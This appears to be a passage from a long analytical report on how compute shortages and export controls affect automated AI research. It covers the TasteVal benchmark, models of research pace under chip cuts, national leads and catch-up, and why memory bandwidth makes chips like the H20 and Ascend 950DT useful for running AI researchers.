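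*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly with a benchmark of eight research tasks, on topics including choosing pre-training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them. In an example task that isn't in the benchmark, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model learns to predict good-quality text as well as possible.

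The AI system under test only plans experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. The AI system can do any amount of thinking within the overall time limit.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. Most of the benchmark's results are ratios to the best human attempt on each task. If the best human needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the AI system needed 10, the AI system has a compute multiplier of 2, as if its skill had doubled the speed of the experiment hardware.

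The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence that better AI researchers can get more out of a fixed number of chips. The comparison is between different models, so it isn't evidence that adding more AI researchers would have the same effect.

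Another test comes closer to the strong form. It kept the model the same and varied how much it thought. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. They also ran it at maximum effort with forced thinking, which required it to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with each step. In the main results it was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so the model needed less than half as much experiment compute at maximum effort as at low. With forced thinking, the model also began to write down numerical predictions before its experiments and to list the conditions under which it would stop one.

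The last step brought a smaller and less certain gain. On the six tasks used for this comparison, forced thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute as maximum effort alone. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

It also raised the total cost of a run by 53 per cent. The paper's cost figures imply an increase of very roughly $140, from about $260 to $400. At the paper's rental price of $2.50 an hour, the same money would pay for another 55 hours on an H100, more than doubling the 40-hour budget. Past maximum effort, money therefore seems better spent on more experiments than on more thinking. The comparison somewhat understates the value of more thinking, because a developer pays less than the customer price to run its own model and the extra chip-hours would make the project take longer.

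AI systems are also getting better at predicting results. When the best models are given a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same run, their errors are about halfway between those of a crude guess (that the score won't change from last time) and the smallest error that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90 per cent of this gap by about October 2030. For the next few years, most experiments would still have to be run.

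The benchmark probably makes experiments look easier to replace than they are in a leading company. Scoring is quick and precise, one chip is enough, and the research question is given. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The AI systems also mostly adapted and combined known methods. In 540 of their final submissions, no component was new to the literature. The multiplier measures how soon a system reaches the human expert's score, not how good its final result is. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts'.

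On the other hand, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to maximize the AI systems' performance, and a company could spend much more on each question.

Jaffe and Sherburn also add their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which better AI had helped only by making inference more productive. On TasteVal's recent trend, each point on the capabilities index makes experiment compute about 15 per cent more productive, almost exactly the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In a fully automated laboratory, acceleration would then sustain itself over most of the range of estimates, for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. If human researchers still accounted for a third of spending, acceleration would not sustain itself once experiments accounted for more than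 about 30 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on one-chip tasks carries over to experiments on thousands of chips.

### The strong and weak forms after the objection

The strong form looks doubtful for today's companies. They appear to spend far more on experiments than on running AI researchers, and in the one test of extra thinking, the gains shrank as the thinking increased. More copies of the AI researchers would still help a company that had too few to keep its experiment chips busy with good ideas, but beyond that point they would mostly compete for the same chips.

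Running AI researchers could come to require more compute than their experiments. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, if each copy needed ten times as much inference, running it would take 15 H100-equivalents, more than the 9 it has for experiments. Ord suggests that the first expert-level systems may need a great deal of inference, which makes the strong form more plausible for a time.

The objection is much less of a problem for the weak form. In the formula for research effort, doubling both inputs doubles the result whatever the value of σ. Once AI does all the research, a company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies and give each the same experiment budget as before. If useful experiments have to grow with frontier runs, the company must choose between running more experiments and training a larger model, but it needs chips for either. The greater threat to the weak form is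 Barnett's finding that many important methods took only a few chips to discover. If developers publish such methods, or rivals can rediscover them with few chips, a company with far more chips may do most of the research without getting far ahead.

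## What a shortfall in total compute costs

Suppose export controls leave a country with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have. An estimate of the damage has to combine the loss of experiments with the loss of AI researchers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a simple estimate of this kind while discussing *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 essay by Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab.

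Josephson argued that the most valuable advances, such as the transformer, show their full value only with a lot of compute, so export controls would slow their discovery but not stop progress. The commenter thought the evidence was weak. Josephson's team had tested only one compute-dependent method, on a model of 165 million parameters. The three largest advances the team identified had also first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 operations, some ten million times smaller than a frontier training run in 2025. But the commenter agreed that a shortage of compute would slow research substantially, and estimated by how much.

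### Five times less compute

The estimate gives research labour and experiment compute equal weight:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

This is the σ = 1 case from the previous section. If people do the research, losing four fifths of the chips leaves less compute for experiments but doesn't change the amount of labour, so progress slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2.

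If AI does the research, the country can also run only a fifth as many researchers. Each is as fast and as capable as before. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, labour grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so the exponent on that number is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

pace of progress ∝ (number of AI researchers)^0.25 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Having fewer experiments still slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2, and having fewer researchers slows it by a further factor of 5^0.25 ≈ 1.5, for a combined slowdown of 5^0.75 ≈ 3.3. The commenter rounds this up to 3.5 because they expect experiments to matter more once research is automated, and they expect a shortage of chips to make each AI researcher somewhat slower and perhaps less capable.

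The exponents are informed guesses. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027* imply slightly different ones, 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for the number of researchers, which also add up to 0.75. But both sets are based on opinion, since nobody has measured the effect of cutting a laboratory's chips fivefold. The slowdown would be smaller if research depended mainly on data from outside the company, though the commenter doubts the difference would be big.

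### How to divide the chips

A laboratory with total research compute C has to choose what share, s, to spend on running AI researchers. The rest goes to experiments, so

pace ∝ (s × C)^0.25 × ((1 − s) × C)^0.5 = C^0.75 × s^0.25 × (1 − s)^0.5.

Moving a little compute from experiments to researchers produces a gain proportional to 0.25 ÷ s and a loss proportional to 0.5 ÷ (1 − s). These are equal at s = 1/3, so the best split uses a third of the chips to run researchers and two thirds to run their experiments.

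This result doesn't depend on C, so large and small laboratories should divide their chips the same way. If they do, the pace depends only on C^0.75, which is the weak form of the claim. The strong form has much less support, because ten times more compute for running researchers, without more for experiments, raises the pace only 1.8-fold, while ten times more for both raises it 5.6-fold.

Halving total research compute makes progress 41 per cent slower. Small errors in how that compute is split between AI researchers and experiments have much less effect. An even split makes progress about 4 per cent slower than the best split. The late-2027 split in Dean's forecast, which gives 6 per cent of the company's compute to AI researchers and 35 per cent to experiments, makes it about 8 per cent slower than the best split.

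Dean's split might also be right and the exponents wrong. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an input's exponent is proportional to its share of spending, so Dean's figures imply an exponent on researchers only about a sixth as large as the one on experiments. With that ratio and an exponent of 0.5 on experiments, a fivefold cut in chips slows progress about 2.6-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

Other assumptions give a moderate range of results:

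| Assumption | Exponent on researchers | Exponent on experiments | Slowdown with 5 times less compute | Slowdown with 10 times less | Best share for running researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's exponents | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Heavier penalty (λ = 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 20% |
| No penalty (λ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Labour matters more (0.7 to 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 54% |
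| Experiments matter more (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 18% |

The best share for researchers varies a lot between rows, but a fivefold shortage slows progress at least 2.7-fold in every row. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast companies should develop AI, uses a lower exponent of 0.5 on all research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. With that exponent, a fivefold cut slows even automated research only 2.2-fold.

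### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments. The less it can, the more a shortage of chips slows progress. With human researchers and equal weights, a fivefold cut in experiment compute slows progress threefold at σ = 0.5 and fivefold at σ = 0. An automated laboratory can reduce the slowdown by moving chips from running researchers to experiments. If it had the two in balance before a fivefold cut in its total chips, with a third of them running researchers, progress at σ = 0 becomes about 3.8 times slower, compared with the 3.3 times that the formula gives. Poor substitution therefore makes the strong form of the claim less plausible and the weak form more so.

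The slowdown also depends on what the parallelisation penalty applies to. The commenter applies it only to researchers, but experiments run side by side can also duplicate one another. Whitfill and Wu apply it to labour and experiments combined. With λ = 0.5, a fivefold cut in both then makes progress 2.2 times slower, whatever the value of σ.

Whitfill and Wu's other version is a harder case, because useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. A country with a fifth of the chips can run as many of these experiments as before if it cuts its training runs to a fifth of their size, but it will then be learning how to build smaller models. If it keeps its training runs at the old size, it has to cut experiments even more than fivefold. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they make the training run and the experiments more efficient by the same factor.

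The same discovery can also be more useful to whoever has more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of this effect from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute that an LSTM, an older design, needed to perform as well. At 10^17 operations, it needed only one twenty-eighth. Better algorithms made pre-training compute about 21,400 times more effective between 2017 and 2025 if training runs grew as they actually did, but only 155 times if runs stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing runs and every 13 months with runs of fixed size.

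If future advances follow this pattern, the formula understates the effect of a shortage, because an actor with small training runs makes fewer discoveries and also gains less from each one. However, the estimates cover only how well models predict text. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

### Whose total counts

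The formula applies to chips that serve one research programme. It applies to a country's total only if the country's laboratories pool their chips or share their findings, and the same is true of an alliance. Chips in an allied country speed up the research if they run the same programme, but not if they serve a separate company that keeps its results secret.

Suppose country A has 10 units of compute and country B has 1. Five laboratories each own a fifth of A's chips and use half their compute to serve customers, which leaves each with 1 unit for research. B pools its chips and gives 90 per cent of them, or 0.9 units, to research. Although A has ten times the compute, each of its laboratories progresses only about 8 per cent faster than B.

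A could change this in several ways:

| Arrangement in country A | Research compute of its largest programme | Pace compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate laboratories, half for customers | 1 | 1.1 |
| One laboratory raises its research share to 90% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Two laboratories merge, half for customers | 2 | 1.8 |
| All five merge, half for customers | 5 | 3.6 |
| All five merge, 90% for research | 9 | 5.6 |

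Taking chips away from customers is probably the quickest option, since it requires no agreement between competitors. It is also expensive, because customers' payments help fund the next year's chips. A laboratory could do it for a few months at a decisive moment, or for longer if investors or the government covered the lost income. Dean expects the leading company to take some chips away from customers by late 2027.

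A merger would have to combine staff, software and security arrangements that the companies built separately, which could easily take a year. A government might get part of the benefit sooner by making laboratories share their results. If they shared everything immediately and coordinated their experiments, they would effectively be one programme and could progress up to 3.6 times as fast as B. If they only exchanged finished results, they would still repeat many of one another's failed experiments.

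The ten-to-one ratio is close to one estimate of America's compute advantage over China. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the advantage at about tenfold and thinks export policy could raise it to 30-fold or cut it to 1.7-fold. Under the arrangements in the example, a 30-fold advantage would let each of A's laboratories progress about 2.5 times as fast as B. At 1.7-fold, B would progress about 3.5 times as fast as any of them. A country that divides its chips among competitors therefore needs a large national advantage to keep even one of them ahead.

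Dean's April 2025 forecast has a similar pattern. He assumed OpenAI would be the leader and expected it to use about 20 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, with Google's most advanced AI work using 16 per cent and xAI 12 per cent. He expected China to use about 13 per cent, including 12 per cent in a single national effort. The three American companies together would have four times as much compute as that effort, but OpenAI alone would have less than twice as much. After subtracting the chips that serve its customers, OpenAI would be only about a third faster by the formula. So far, though, China's chips are also divided among many companies, so a comparison of today's laboratories favours the American ones much more.

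### From pace to lead

A lead from faster progress builds up over time. Suppose two actors start with equally good models, and one progresses 3.3 times as fast because it has five times the compute. After a year, the slower one is where the faster one was after 3.6 months, so it is 8.4 months behind. At its own pace, it would need another 28 months to get where the leader is now. In the example of A and B, the 8 per cent difference gives a lead of less than a month after a year.

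This arithmetic assumes each actor's pace stays constant, but stocks of chips are growing quickly. In one scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory starts by giving half of its compute to capabilities research. A laboratory that starts a year later can follow the same path with only an eighth of its compute, because its total has quadrupled in the meantime.

By the same reasoning, if everyone's chips quadruple each year, having a quarter of the leader's compute means having what the leader had a year ago. Such a rival stays about a year behind if it also reaches the starting point a year late. If it starts level, perhaps with a copied model, it gradually falls back to a year behind. In general,

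lag in months ≈ 12 × log(ratio of the two totals) ÷ log(4),

which gives about 14 months for a fivefold shortage and 20 months for a tenfold one. In this model the eventual lag doesn't depend on the exponent, so it avoids much of the uncertainty in the earlier calculations. It does depend on the follower's chips continuing to grow as fast as the leader's. If both stocks stop growing, the lag has no upper limit. A control that slows the growth of the follower's stock widens the gap every year.

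*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth in the length of task AI can do, provided research labour slows down too. If labour keeps growing as before, growth in task length would fall by about 45 per cent. Automated research is closer to the first case because its labour runs on the same chips.

A 14-month lag matters more when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could raise the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half. A follower 14 months behind during that period would face a much larger gap in ability than one with the same lag today.

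### How quickly advances spread

The follower can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, or work out a method from the little that the leader reveals, so it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to reproducing it within seven months. Its system scored 80 per cent on one measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 per cent, and used roughly half the training compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reimplement the idea.

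MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability will fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At the central rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about nine months. It would take five months at the fastest rate in the interval and more than three years at the slowest.

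American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, far less than the 20 months that the growth formula gives for a tenfold shortfall in compute. Copying, including distillation, probably explains part of the difference. The leading Chinese companies may also have more than a tenth of their American rivals' compute.

If a rival learns of each advance seven months after the leader makes it and needs three more months for a training run, the leader's advantage in methods can't grow much beyond ten months, however many more chips it has. This delayed spread of methods would roughly halve a 20-month lead but would not shorten a one-month lead, because the leader's newest advances would not yet have reached the rival.

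Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The leader keeps improving while the follower trains its new model, and the leader can also copy the follower's advances, especially if the follower publishes its models. Researchers also move between the two in both directions. A copied method may also help less in a smaller training run, as the transformer did.

Secrecy can make a large difference too. Greenblatt reports in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that he heard from a credible source that OpenAI had the advances behind o1 for some time before releasing it. Its employees believed that other leading companies had already worked out similar methods, but those companies were well behind. Greenblatt concludes that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, despite many press reports about the project.

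Rivals caught up quickly only after the release, when they could see that the approach worked and study what the model did. If a company used its best AI researchers only internally, rivals would have much less to learn from. Its advances could then take considerably longer than seven months to spread, and the company would have more time to turn its extra compute into a lead.

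## Which chips are good for running AI researchers

Comparing two actors' totals in H100-equivalents assumes that processing speed determines how useful a chip is. For running AI researchers, the comparison can be wrong by a factor of eight. The best-known example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export limits. It has 15 per cent of an H100's processing performance but reads its memory faster.

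### Reading and writing

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates tokens, but processing speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, because the chips use each parameter they fetch from memory for many tokens at once. Training is much the same as reading a prompt in this respect. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that chips typically use only about 10 per cent of their processing speed while generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

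Large batches make fuller use of the processors. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte and each new token needs two operations per parameter. An H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes. Ignoring the caches, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the chip is writing

296 ÷ (2 × 4.0) = 37 texts at once.

With small batches, the H20 is about 19 per cent faster than the H100. But its output stops growing at 37 texts per batch, while the H100's keeps growing until about 295. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 texts and produces nearly seven times as much with very large batches.

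These crossover points shift with the model's design and the length of the text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the chips need bigger batches before arithmetic becomes the limit. Long texts also give the chips more cache to read. Both help the H20. But DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache shrinks it by more than 90 per cent, which Somala says makes processing speed more important for short and medium texts.

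Memory size limits how many texts a chip can work on at once. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a later version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of these chips could hold the model but had room for only one text of a million tokens. Spreading the model over 16 chips made room for four, although each text took longer to write.

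### How the ranking changes

The table uses the makers' published specifications. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* gives the processing speeds of Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, one of the most advanced Chinese chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 6,400 | 4.0 | 144 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 80 |
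| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 141 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 192 |

The H20 has the lowest TPP, and the H100 and H200 have the same TPP. The H100 has the least memory and the lowest memory bandwidth, while the H200 has clearly more of both than the H100 or H20. The B200 leads on every measure, with 15 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth.

Tests show the same pattern. In vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a recent Nvidia chip read prompts about eight times as fast as an H200, although its memory is less than twice as fast. LMSYS compared the 141-gigabyte H20 with Nvidia's B300, which has about 46 times the arithmetic speed at the precisions used and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. When writing a single text, a server produced 271 tokens a second with H20s and 384 with B300s, only 1.42 times as many. Writing one text at a time is the best case for the H20, and no company would run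 a large AI workforce that way.

### How the thresholds produced the H20

The first US limits, in October 2022, applied to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Fast links matter most for large training runs. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but nearly all of the H100's processing performance. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the H800 was sold for nearly seven months before the government stopped its sale in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

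The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. It covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. It also created a lower band for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

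The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

148 × 16 = 2,368,

just 1.3 per cent below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also just under the limit. Neither rule measured memory, so Nvidia was free to give the H20 more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

### Should the United States have sold it?

Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. IFP urged the US government to block the order, mainly because the H20 was "20% faster" than the banned H100 at inference.

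The 20 per cent figure comes from a SemiAnalysis article of November 2023, before the H20 went on sale. It almost exactly matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, and Somala says it applies to small batches. It therefore applies to an H20 running a few fast copies of an AI researcher rather than as many slow copies as possible. A laboratory may well prefer fast copies, since extra speed avoids the parallelisation penalty.

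IFP had other arguments besides that figure. Developers were using inference to produce training data and for reinforcement learning, so a chip built for inference could also help them make better models. The order would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a chip for an American buyer. Somala argued that more inference capacity would let more automated AI researchers work in parallel, and that even a small early advantage could compound.

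Somala also argued that Chinese developers might use their chips so efficiently that they could run more inference than American ones despite having far less hardware. This argument is less convincing. It relies on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek had published the methods behind the saving, so American companies could use them too.

In April 2025, shortly after IFP published its proposal, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. A rule already banned sales for any supercomputer of 200 petaflops or more within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. IFP calculated that the buyers would have needed at least 494 separate clusters to stay below the limit, which no company that wanted to train large models would build.

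Small clusters are good enough for running AI researchers, though. If eight H20s can run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a cluster of 2,700 could be split into more than 330 servers, each running its own copy of the model on its own group of texts. A buyer that only wanted to run models could have obeyed the supercomputer rule without giving up much. The rule gave the government a legal way to stop the order, but it was aimed at training.

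Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that banning chip sales to China gives the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitors. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of that market before the controls, and that its Chinese rivals had since become "giants". He called giving up the market "a disservice to our country" in another interview, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of sales add that Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia chips if they can buy them, and will help Huawei improve its own if they can't.

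Events since then partly support this. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a partnership in which Huawei supplies chips and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and engineers who make the chips easier to use. They say DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs, and expect it to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. But their report also suggests that the controls were holding DeepSeek back. And more sales might not have prevented the partnership, because Beijing wanted a domestic industry anyway.

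The administration reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, and Nvidia agreed in August to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed. President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, with a 25 per cent tariff. This was a much larger concession because the H200 matches the H100 in processing performance and beats the H20 on every measure in the table. AP reports that by then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead.

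On 17 November 2026, a week after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips there (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). The H20s that Nvidia has already sold still work, and LMSYS described them as widely deployed in August 2026. Their processing speed was poor even by 2023 standards, but their memory is still half as fast as a B200's. Chips for running models therefore go out of date more slowly than chips for training, and a late ban leaves more useful hardware behind.

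### Huawei and the other inference chips

Reading a prompt and writing a response need different things from a chip, so makers have begun to build separate chips for each. 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) explains that Huawei uses the same processor in two products. The Ascend 950PR, meant mainly for reading prompts, has cheaper memory. The 950DT, meant for writing and for training, has 144 gigabytes of faster memory. A company that buys both can reserve the faster memory for writing and training.

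The American company Groq went further and left HBM out of its first chip. Each chip keeps its part of the model in 230 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, which it can read at about 80 terabytes a second. This makes generating text very fast, but a 500-gigabyte model would need more than 2,000 chips.

The best evidence on Chinese chips comes from DeepSeek, which said on 1 December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the figures cover two hours of operation, in which the average request had about 98,000 tokens of input and the chips wrote each answer at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek also published results for a rival chip that it didn't name. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from DeepSeek's software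 that it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives both sets of figures:

| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip | Ascend as share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new input (tokens a second) | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Writing (tokens a second) | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Revenue per hour at off-peak prices (yuan) | 118 | 318 | 37% |

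Huawei's 950DT has 18 per cent of a B200's total processing performance (TPP), so if the rival chip was a B200, TPP understates the 950DT's usefulness for generating text by a factor of more than two. An estimate of China's AI workforce that converts Ascend chips to H100-equivalents could be too low by a similar factor.

The comparison depends on how many texts each chip handles at once. 钛媒体's contributor read the values off DeepSeek's charts by hand and found that the Ascend generated text 93 per cent as fast as the B200 with eight texts per chip, 47 per cent with 64, and 36 per cent with 256. DeepSeek didn't say how many texts each chip handles in its live service. Dividing 7,409 tokens a second by 138 tokens a second for each text suggests about 54, so the 93 per cent figure is a poor guide to normal use.

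DeepSeek's figures also show that an agent's inputs can be very long but need little new processing. The system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input in earlier requests and saved the results, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. A research agent would probably benefit in the same way, because at each step it sends the model nearly the same code and notes as before. That makes fast processors less important and puts more of the load on memory and storage.

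DeepSeek published these figures itself and didn't disclose how many Ascends it has or what share of its traffic they handle. Its head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The December figures show only that Huawei's current chips are good enough to run models, which is easier than training models on them. 赵 reports that DeepSeek plans to train a new model on the next generation of Ascends.

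### Why high-bandwidth memory matters to both sides

The H20, the H200, the B200 and the Ascend 950DT rely on HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it.

The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. According to IFP, news of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The restriction also covered only HBM sold separately, and an H20 comes with 96 gigabytes already attached. The order for 1.3 million H20s would therefore have brought China as much HBM as about 870,000 Ascend 950DTs contain. Chinese companies could have run models on the H20s, although they couldn't have moved the memory to their own chips.

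Huawei now uses memory of its own design, though quality seems to be a serious problem. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the processors and HBM stacks for the Ascend 950 meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, so it sells many versions of the same chip. An actor short of good HBM can use cheaper memory for reading prompts, as Huawei does with the 950PR, but nobody has found an equally cheap substitute for writing long texts with a large model. A control on HBM therefore limits an AI workforce even where a country can make its own processors. (A later section discusses how soon such controls take effect.)

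### What a per-chip limit should measure

If the main concern is the number of AI researchers an actor can run, a limit should cover memory bandwidth, which the first two sets of US thresholds left out. IFP proposed two ways to do this. The government could restrict every data-centre chip containing HBM that it already controls when sold separately, which would reuse existing definitions. Or it could add bandwidth to the measures it already uses, which would make the limit easier to adjust as chips improve. The January 2026 rule on sales to China already limits both bandwidth and TPP.

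A limit on each chip's bandwidth would not fully restrict its usefulness for running AI researchers. Two chips that each read 2 terabytes a second can together do much of the work of one that reads 4, if they have fast links within the server. The limit would therefore make an AI workforce more expensive without capping its size. Memory size also matters, because a chip with fast but small memory can't hold many long texts. Bandwidth is also a poor measure of how fast a chip reads new prompts, so a chip like the 950PR could stay under the limit and still do that part of the work.

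If experiments are the tighter limit, TPP matters more again. Many experiments train small models, and for those an H20 is about a seventh as useful as an H100. But reinforcement learning experiments consist largely of rollouts, which need bandwidth, and some other experiments only run existing models and score their answers.

Chips that are good only for running models can also free better chips for experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 H100s to run AI researchers and 200 for experiments. This is the best split of 300 H100s under the commenter's exponents in the previous section. At the H20's small-batch speed, 84 H20s could do the work of the 100 H100s. All 300 H100s could then run experiments, and research would go 1.5^0.5 = 1.22 times as fast. The 84 H20s have the same total TPP as about 13 H100s, but adding 13 H100s instead would speed up research by only about 3 per cent.

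The benefit is smaller under other assumptions. With very large batches, the laboratory would need about 670 H20s to replace the 100 H100s. If it divided its research chips as Dean forecasts for late 2027, it would have fewer H100s to free, and the gain would be about 8 per cent instead of 22. But in either case, a limit based only on TPP would understate the H20's value, especially to a buyer that already owns chips suited to training.

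## Controls on total quantity: sales volumes, rented compute and smuggling

Even a per-chip limit that took full account of memory bandwidth would not stop a buyer from ordering more chips. On the weak form of the claim, an actor's total compute is what counts, and a chip adds to that total whether a laboratory buys it, rents it abroad or gets it from a smuggler. Closing one route can shift demand to the others. In the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

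### A cap on sales

US rules used to limit only how powerful a chip sold to China could be. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, also limits how many chips a company can sell there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the rule.

BIS had normally refused licences for chips like the H200. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 fails both. Only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit these limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

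The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers. An independent US laboratory must check each shipment. The seller must also name any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers since its launch.

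A per-chip limit makes compute more expensive to assemble. A buyer needs about 2.3 million H200s to match the processing performance of 1 million B200s, or 1.7 million to match their memory bandwidth, plus the servers and electricity to run them. A buyer with enough money could make either purchase under a per-chip limit alone, but not under a tight cap on volume.

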